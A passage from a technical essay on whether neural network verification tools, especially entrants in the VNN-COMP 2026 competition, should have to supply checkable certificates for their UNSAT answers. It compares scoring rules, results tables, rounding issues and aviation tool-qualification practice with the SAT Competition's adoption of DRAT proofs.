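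A VNN-LIB 2.0 query does not specify a network file. The user pairs the two when starting the verifier, so anyone storing a certificate should store a hash of the network file and the query with it. Roy and colleagues also stress recording the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions, which people sometimes omit.

### When is a violation real?

The organisers of VNN-COMP have to decide whether a submitted input violates a property, even though the answer can depend on the computer. In earlier years, they allowed small deviations from the property's constraints. Suppose the query is whether y can reach 0.25, and its largest possible value is 0.24995. The correct answer is UNSAT, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 the input that produces 0.24995 counts as a violation, so a tool that answered SAT would also be right under the competition's rules.

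For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter procedure. The organisers run each submitted input through the network with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on an ordinary processor and ignore any output values supplied by the tool. The input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and a violation refutes an UNSAT result only if the output also satisfies its constraints exactly. Violations whose outputs need the tolerance of 0.0001 from the first section are classed separately but still earn full points. In the example, an output of 0.24995 falls into this class, so tools that returned SAT and tools that returned UNSAT can both receive full points.

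Fixing the software version makes the decision reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that close cases still depend on how the reference program rounds. For example, if the largest possible output over the real numbers is 0.24999999, a certificate for UNSAT can be correct. If ONNX Runtime then rounds the output for some input up to 0.25, the organisers would accept that input as a violation and penalise the tool that supplied the certificate. Neither result could settle a claim about the other, because the certificate would be about the network in exact arithmetic and the reference run would be about a slightly different function that includes rounding.

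### What the property leaves out

Even if every step from the file to the processor is correct, a certificate covers only the property in the query. For ACAS Xu, that property restricts the numbers entering the network, but engineers care about the aircraft those numbers are meant to describe. Other code converts sensor readings into those numbers. If it supplies a distance in metres to a network trained on feet, the certificate remains valid but no longer describes the real situation. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the embedding gap.

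Nobody has a precise mathematical description of the images a classifier will receive in use. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that specifications usually approximate this set with small regions around known images. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an allowed change of 0.03 per pixel, the region around one 784-pixel image fills about 10^−958 of the input space. Most of that space is meaningless noise, but a new photograph of the same object will almost certainly fall outside every verified region too. To get a guarantee for the new photograph, someone would have to verify the network again around it.

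Ordinary changes to a verified image can also move it outside the verified region. Brightening every pixel by 0.05 exceeds the limit of 0.03. Moving a white digit on a black background one pixel to the side changes some pixels along its edge from 0 to 1, over 30 times the limit, although a person would barely notice. The certificate does not cover either changed image, and the network may misclassify them.

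## The verification competition and the case for requiring certificates

If certificates become a norm, VNN-COMP is a likely place for that to start. The competition sets the file formats that verifiers have to read, and developers tune their tools to its benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs for UNSAT answers as a longer-term goal.

### How the 2026 competition scored answers

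A tool received 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. A timeout, a crash or the answer "unknown" scored zero. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

For most queries, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. When tools disagree, a tool that answered SAT must back its answer with an input that violates the property. If any tool submits a valid violating input, the UNSAT answers to that query are wrong; otherwise, they are accepted and earn full points.

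Under this rule, a tool gains on average by guessing UNSAT whenever the chance that another tool finds a violation is below 1 in 16. That chance can be much lower than the chance that a violation exists, so guessing is safest on the hardest queries.

### The results

| Place | Tool | Score | UNSAT answers | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1 |
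| 2 | vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

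The last column counts both false UNSAT answers and SAT answers that came without a valid violating input. These SAT answers probably make up most of Agate's total, because of the bug described earlier.

Wrong answers can change the ranking. NeuralSAT had 86 incorrect results on the language-processing benchmark SafeNLP and 8 on SoundnessBench, and its score on both fell to zero. If it had returned "unknown" on those 94 queries, it would have scored about 140 points more and finished third, ahead of PyRAT. But a benchmark score cannot fall below zero, so further wrong answers have no effect once a tool has lost all its points on that benchmark.

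Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. They describe it as "vibe-coded", which usually means telling an AI system what you want and letting it write the code. The verifier combines bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound search on graphics processors. Bak is also one of the competition's organisers, and both men worked on nnenum, an older verifier that came eleventh.

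No tool refuted any of vibecheck's UNSAT answers. This is encouraging, but it is the same limited evidence that supports every other entrant. Certificates would be especially useful for a verifier like this, because possibly nobody has read all of its code closely, and a sound checker gives the same assurance regardless of who or what wrote the verifier.

### Answers that nobody refuted

The organisers credited the thirteen tools with a total of 13,202 UNSAT answers without checking a certificate for any of them.

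SobolBox, whose developer calls its UNSAT answers unsound, received the full 100 points on two benchmarks. Without those answers, it would have lost about 224 of its 451 points. SobolBox did not prove these answers, though many are probably correct, since tools that attempt a proof gave the same answer to many of the same queries.

ACT answered UNSAT on all 200 queries about vision transformers, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, did so on 123. ACT was much weaker elsewhere, with 35 UNSAT answers on an image benchmark where α,β-CROWN had 127, and 1 of 50 on SAT ReLU. The case resembles Marabou's unsound answers on vision transformers in 2023. ACT's answers may all be correct, but the competition cannot confirm this for up to 77 queries that only ACT answered. These answers also lowered other tools' scores, because the organisers scale scores to the best tool. α,β-CROWN received 61.5 points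 on the vision transformer benchmark instead of 100.

### Earlier rounds

The organisers have changed how they settle disagreements between tools several times. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer. That year, the organisers identified wrong answers either by majority vote or by finding a single tool that disagreed with all the others. Neither method requires evidence that an answer is correct, and a majority can be wrong.

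*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) reports a query on which α,β-CROWN answered SAT and a tool called Cgdtest answered UNSAT. The α,β-CROWN team later supplied a violating input, so SAT was correct. The organisers still penalised α,β-CROWN, because the rules required evidence for SAT and the tool had not saved the input to disk during the competition. If the rules had also required evidence for UNSAT, Cgdtest could not have supplied a valid certificate.

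The organisers raised the penalty to 150 points after 2022. A higher penalty discourages guessing, but it has no effect on a false answer that nobody refutes.

In 2025, the number of wrong answers depended heavily on how the organisers judged violating inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* gives two sets of results, one with no tolerance for rounding and one with a tolerance of one millionth. SobolBox had 55 incorrect results under the strict test and 437 under the tolerant one. Its count of correct UNSAT answers fell by the same 382, from 1,122 to 740. The combined count for four other tools fell by 51. An input that counts as a violation only with the tolerance does not prove that an UNSAT answer is false, so the true number of errors is unknown.

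The 2025 report listed requiring UNSAT proofs as a longer-term goal, and the 2026 report repeats the sentence without adding a date or format. The competition's website does not give a date or format either. VNN-COMP asks tool developers for scripts that install, prepare and run their tools, and invites them to submit a short paper.

### Does agreement between tools replace a certificate?

If several tools return UNSAT, an error is less likely, provided they do not share the faulty component. Bak and colleagues report that five of the twelve entrants used Gurobi in 2021. In 2026, four of the thirteen entrants (α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright) list it as a requirement for at least some benchmarks, and two more can use it. A rounding error in Gurobi could therefore affect three of the top four tools.

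Entrants also share code and methods for bound propagation. SuperSimple uses auto_LiRPA, the library inside α,β-CROWN, so an error in that library could affect both tools. Bright has its own code but follows the same published methods. n2v reimplements NNV in another programming language, and the same university team developed both. Separate code protects against many programming mistakes, but not against a mistake in a published formula that everyone copies.

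Agreement is strongest on easy benchmarks. On ACAS Xu, five tools each proved 139 properties. They include PyRAT, which uses zonotopes and doesn't list Gurobi, and nnenum, which uses another kind of set representation and a different linear-programming solver. The five tools are unlikely to have all made the same mistake.

On LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark on neural controller stability, only α,β-CROWN and vibecheck gave UNSAT answers. They agreed on all 68, but both can use Gurobi and both choose the slopes of their linear bounds in the same way. Agreement therefore gives the least assurance on hard queries, where users have the fewest other ways to check an answer.

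### How the SAT Competition came to require proofs

The SAT Competition compares solvers for propositional logic, which face the same imbalance between SAT and UNSAT answers. In the 2000s, it offered optional tracks for solvers that could produce proofs. Few solvers entered, partly because the proofs were large and awkward to write.

This changed in 2013, when the competition adopted DRUP, a simpler format in which a solver writes down each condition it learns and each one it deletes. Its successor, DRAT, followed in 2014 and also covers steps that may remove some solutions but never all of them, such as those in many simplification methods. Marijn Heule, Warren Hunt and Nathan Wetzler developed both formats and the checker drat-trim.

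From 2016, solvers in the main track had to produce proofs, but those that didn't could still enter a separate track. Later rounds allowed 5,000 seconds to solve a formula and 40,000 seconds to check the proof, so a slow check did not immediately disqualify an answer.

Most leading solvers needed few changes, because their main method already produces the conditions that a DRAT proof lists. But the requirement discouraged reasoning about parity (whether an even or odd number of variables is true) and about symmetry. Both techniques can shorten a search enormously, but they are hard to express in DRAT, so developers often switched them off. In 2023, the competition began to accept other formats, including VeriPB, which can express symmetry arguments.

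### What carries over to neural networks

| Condition | Logic solvers in 2016 | Neural network verifiers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common input format | Yes | Yes, ONNX and VNN-LIB |
| Common certificate format | Yes, DRAT | No |
| Little extra work for the solver | Usually | Yes for APTP, less so for formats that include the arithmetic |
| Exact reasoning | Yes | No, most verifiers use rounded numbers |
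| Input file fully defines the problem | Yes | No, ONNX has no formal semantics |
| One main solving method | Largely | No |

Certificates lack a common format partly because the methods differ. Marabou, PICID, APTPchecker, ny and TorchLean use different certificates, and new proposals keep appearing. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* proposes an interface that any solver could use, with rules for rewriting certificates in a standard, more compact form. Neither this interface nor Gokavarapu's design has the widespread use that made DRAT a practical requirement.

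APTP is the closest equivalent to DRAT, but if the competition adopted it with APTPchecker, it would check Gurobi-based verifiers with Gurobi.

Rounding is a harder obstacle, because an exact checker may reject the certificate for a correct answer if the verifier's margin was smaller than its rounding error. A fair rule would give such an answer zero points instead of minus 150.

The size of certificates alone need not prevent the competition from requiring them. In 2016, Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a logic proof of about 200 terabytes for a problem about Pythagorean triples. But the competition's networks have up to 138 million weights and biases, while the largest network in the APTP tests had 1.7 million. Even if a certificate is short, the checker has to process the whole network.

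### Trusting a tool's output in aviation

Aircraft certification has long addressed when engineers may rely on a tool. Under DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software, a tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. DO-330, published in 2011, explains how to qualify one.

DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on what an error in the tool could do and how critical the software is. A code generator can put an error into the aircraft's software, so it may need TQL-1. A verifier can only fail to detect an error, so it usually needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if its results replace other checks on highly critical software. At TQL-5, the applicant mainly shows that the tool meets its stated requirements in its intended use, without examining its source code. Tests against those requirements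 could easily miss an error like the average-pooling one in auto_LiRPA.

Certificates offer an alternative to qualifying the tool, because checking a certificate verifies the tool's output. In 2017, Lucas Wagner and colleagues tried both approaches with Kind 2, a program that verifies models of control software. They prepared the documents needed to qualify Kind 2, and also had it write certificates and showed that a qualified proof checker could verify them. A similar arrangement could spare developers from requalifying α,β-CROWN after each change, but they would first need a suitable checker and certificate format.

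The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning that includes formal methods as a possible way to show that a network behaves stably. In April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace released the ForMuLA report on these methods. Its case study is a network that estimates how long aircraft equipment will last. Collins also supplied a benchmark on this task to VNN-COMP. In 2026, seven tools solved all 62 of its queries, and the answer to 45 of them was UNSAT. These queries could be a good first test for certificates in aviation, since the networks use ReLU and verifiers already handle them well.

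No regulator, standard or journal appears to require certificates for robustness claims about neural networks, although EASA has shown interest in formal methods. Some conferences ask reviewers to rerun an author's software, but this only confirms that the verifier produces the same result.

Regulation of other systems could also create a use for certificates. EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human, but it does not require a proof that they do. SafeNLP argues that developers should guarantee this disclosure, formally if possible.

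Users of theorem provers have a more immediate reason to want certificates, because they now trust the verifier and could check a certificate instead. Daggitt and colleagues expect that Vehicle could incorporate proofs from verifiers in future.

### Arguments for a requirement

Requiring certificates would give developers a reason to build tools that produce them. Cordeiro and colleagues write that the field's main priority so far has been efficient algorithms and tools. The competition's scoring reinforces this priority, because a certificate earns no points and takes time to produce. Developers can even lose points if supporting certificates means switching off faster methods.

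Certificates would also help the competition recognise new results. When only one tool can answer a query, there is currently no way to tell from the answer whether it comes from a breakthrough or a bug. With checked certificates, the competition could accept ACT's 200 answers on the evidence supplied with them. People could also come to trust a tool that was written by an unknown developer or an AI without first seeing years of results.

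Developers would also benefit, because a rejected certificate identifies the case in which the reasoning failed. They would not have to wait for another tool to find a violation.

### The cost of checking

Running the checks could be expensive. Carcara averaged 503 seconds per certificate on PICID's ACAS Xu certificates, and at that rate 13,202 certificates would take about 1,845 hours. The time limits in the regular track add up to 132 hours per tool, or at most 1,719 hours for thirteen tools. The organisers already describe the cost of cloud computing as high and have published their evaluation software so that teams can test their tools elsewhere.

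Checking a random sample would take much less computing time. If 20 of a tool's 1,982 UNSAT answers are false and the organisers check 200 certificates at random, the sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one false answer. The tool would still have to write a certificate for every answer, because its developers could not know which ones the organisers would choose.

The verifiers that now produce detailed certificates are much slower. The competition allows 116 seconds per ACAS Xu query, and α,β-CROWN often takes about 2. In its own evaluation, PICID averaged 226 seconds on the queries it shared with other tools. The hardware differed, but the gap is large enough that PICID would probably time out on many competition queries.

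Writing checkers and proving them correct may become easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. Similar methods could help researchers build verified checkers for several formats, or adapt a proof when a format changes. They would not make the certificates smaller or quicker to check.

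### Excluding the strongest methods

Strictly requiring certificates today could exclude the best tools from much of the competition. Only six of the 24 regular benchmarks consist entirely of fully connected ReLU networks, the type that existing certificates handle best. These six benchmarks contain 1,658 of the 3,373 queries, but only 720 of α,β-CROWN's 1,982 UNSAT answers. APTPchecker does not support residual networks, and no published certificate format appears to cover the softmax in vision transformers.

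To get around this, VNN-COMP could follow the SAT Competition's example and add an optional certified track for those six benchmarks, leaving the rest unchanged. It already has two tracks and lets participants vote on which benchmarks belong in the regular one. It could instead give extra points for an accepted certificate, so that tools that don't produce certificates could still take part. In either case, the competition should accept more than one certificate format from the start, since DRAT's history shows that a single format can discourage useful methods.

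### False assurance

A "certified" label could also lead people to trust a result too much. To catch preprocessing errors, the organisers would have to require checkers to start from the original ONNX and VNN-LIB files.

They would also have to specify whether a certificate is about real or floating-point numbers. A competition label that omitted this could be misleading in an aircraft maker's safety case.

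An official checker would concentrate trust in one program, so an error in it could affect every entrant's answers rather than just one verifier's. For years, the SAT Competition used drat-trim, one of the checkers in which Philipp reports soundness defects. Organisers could reduce this risk by using a checker with a machine-checked soundness proof, or by running two checkers that share no code or solver.
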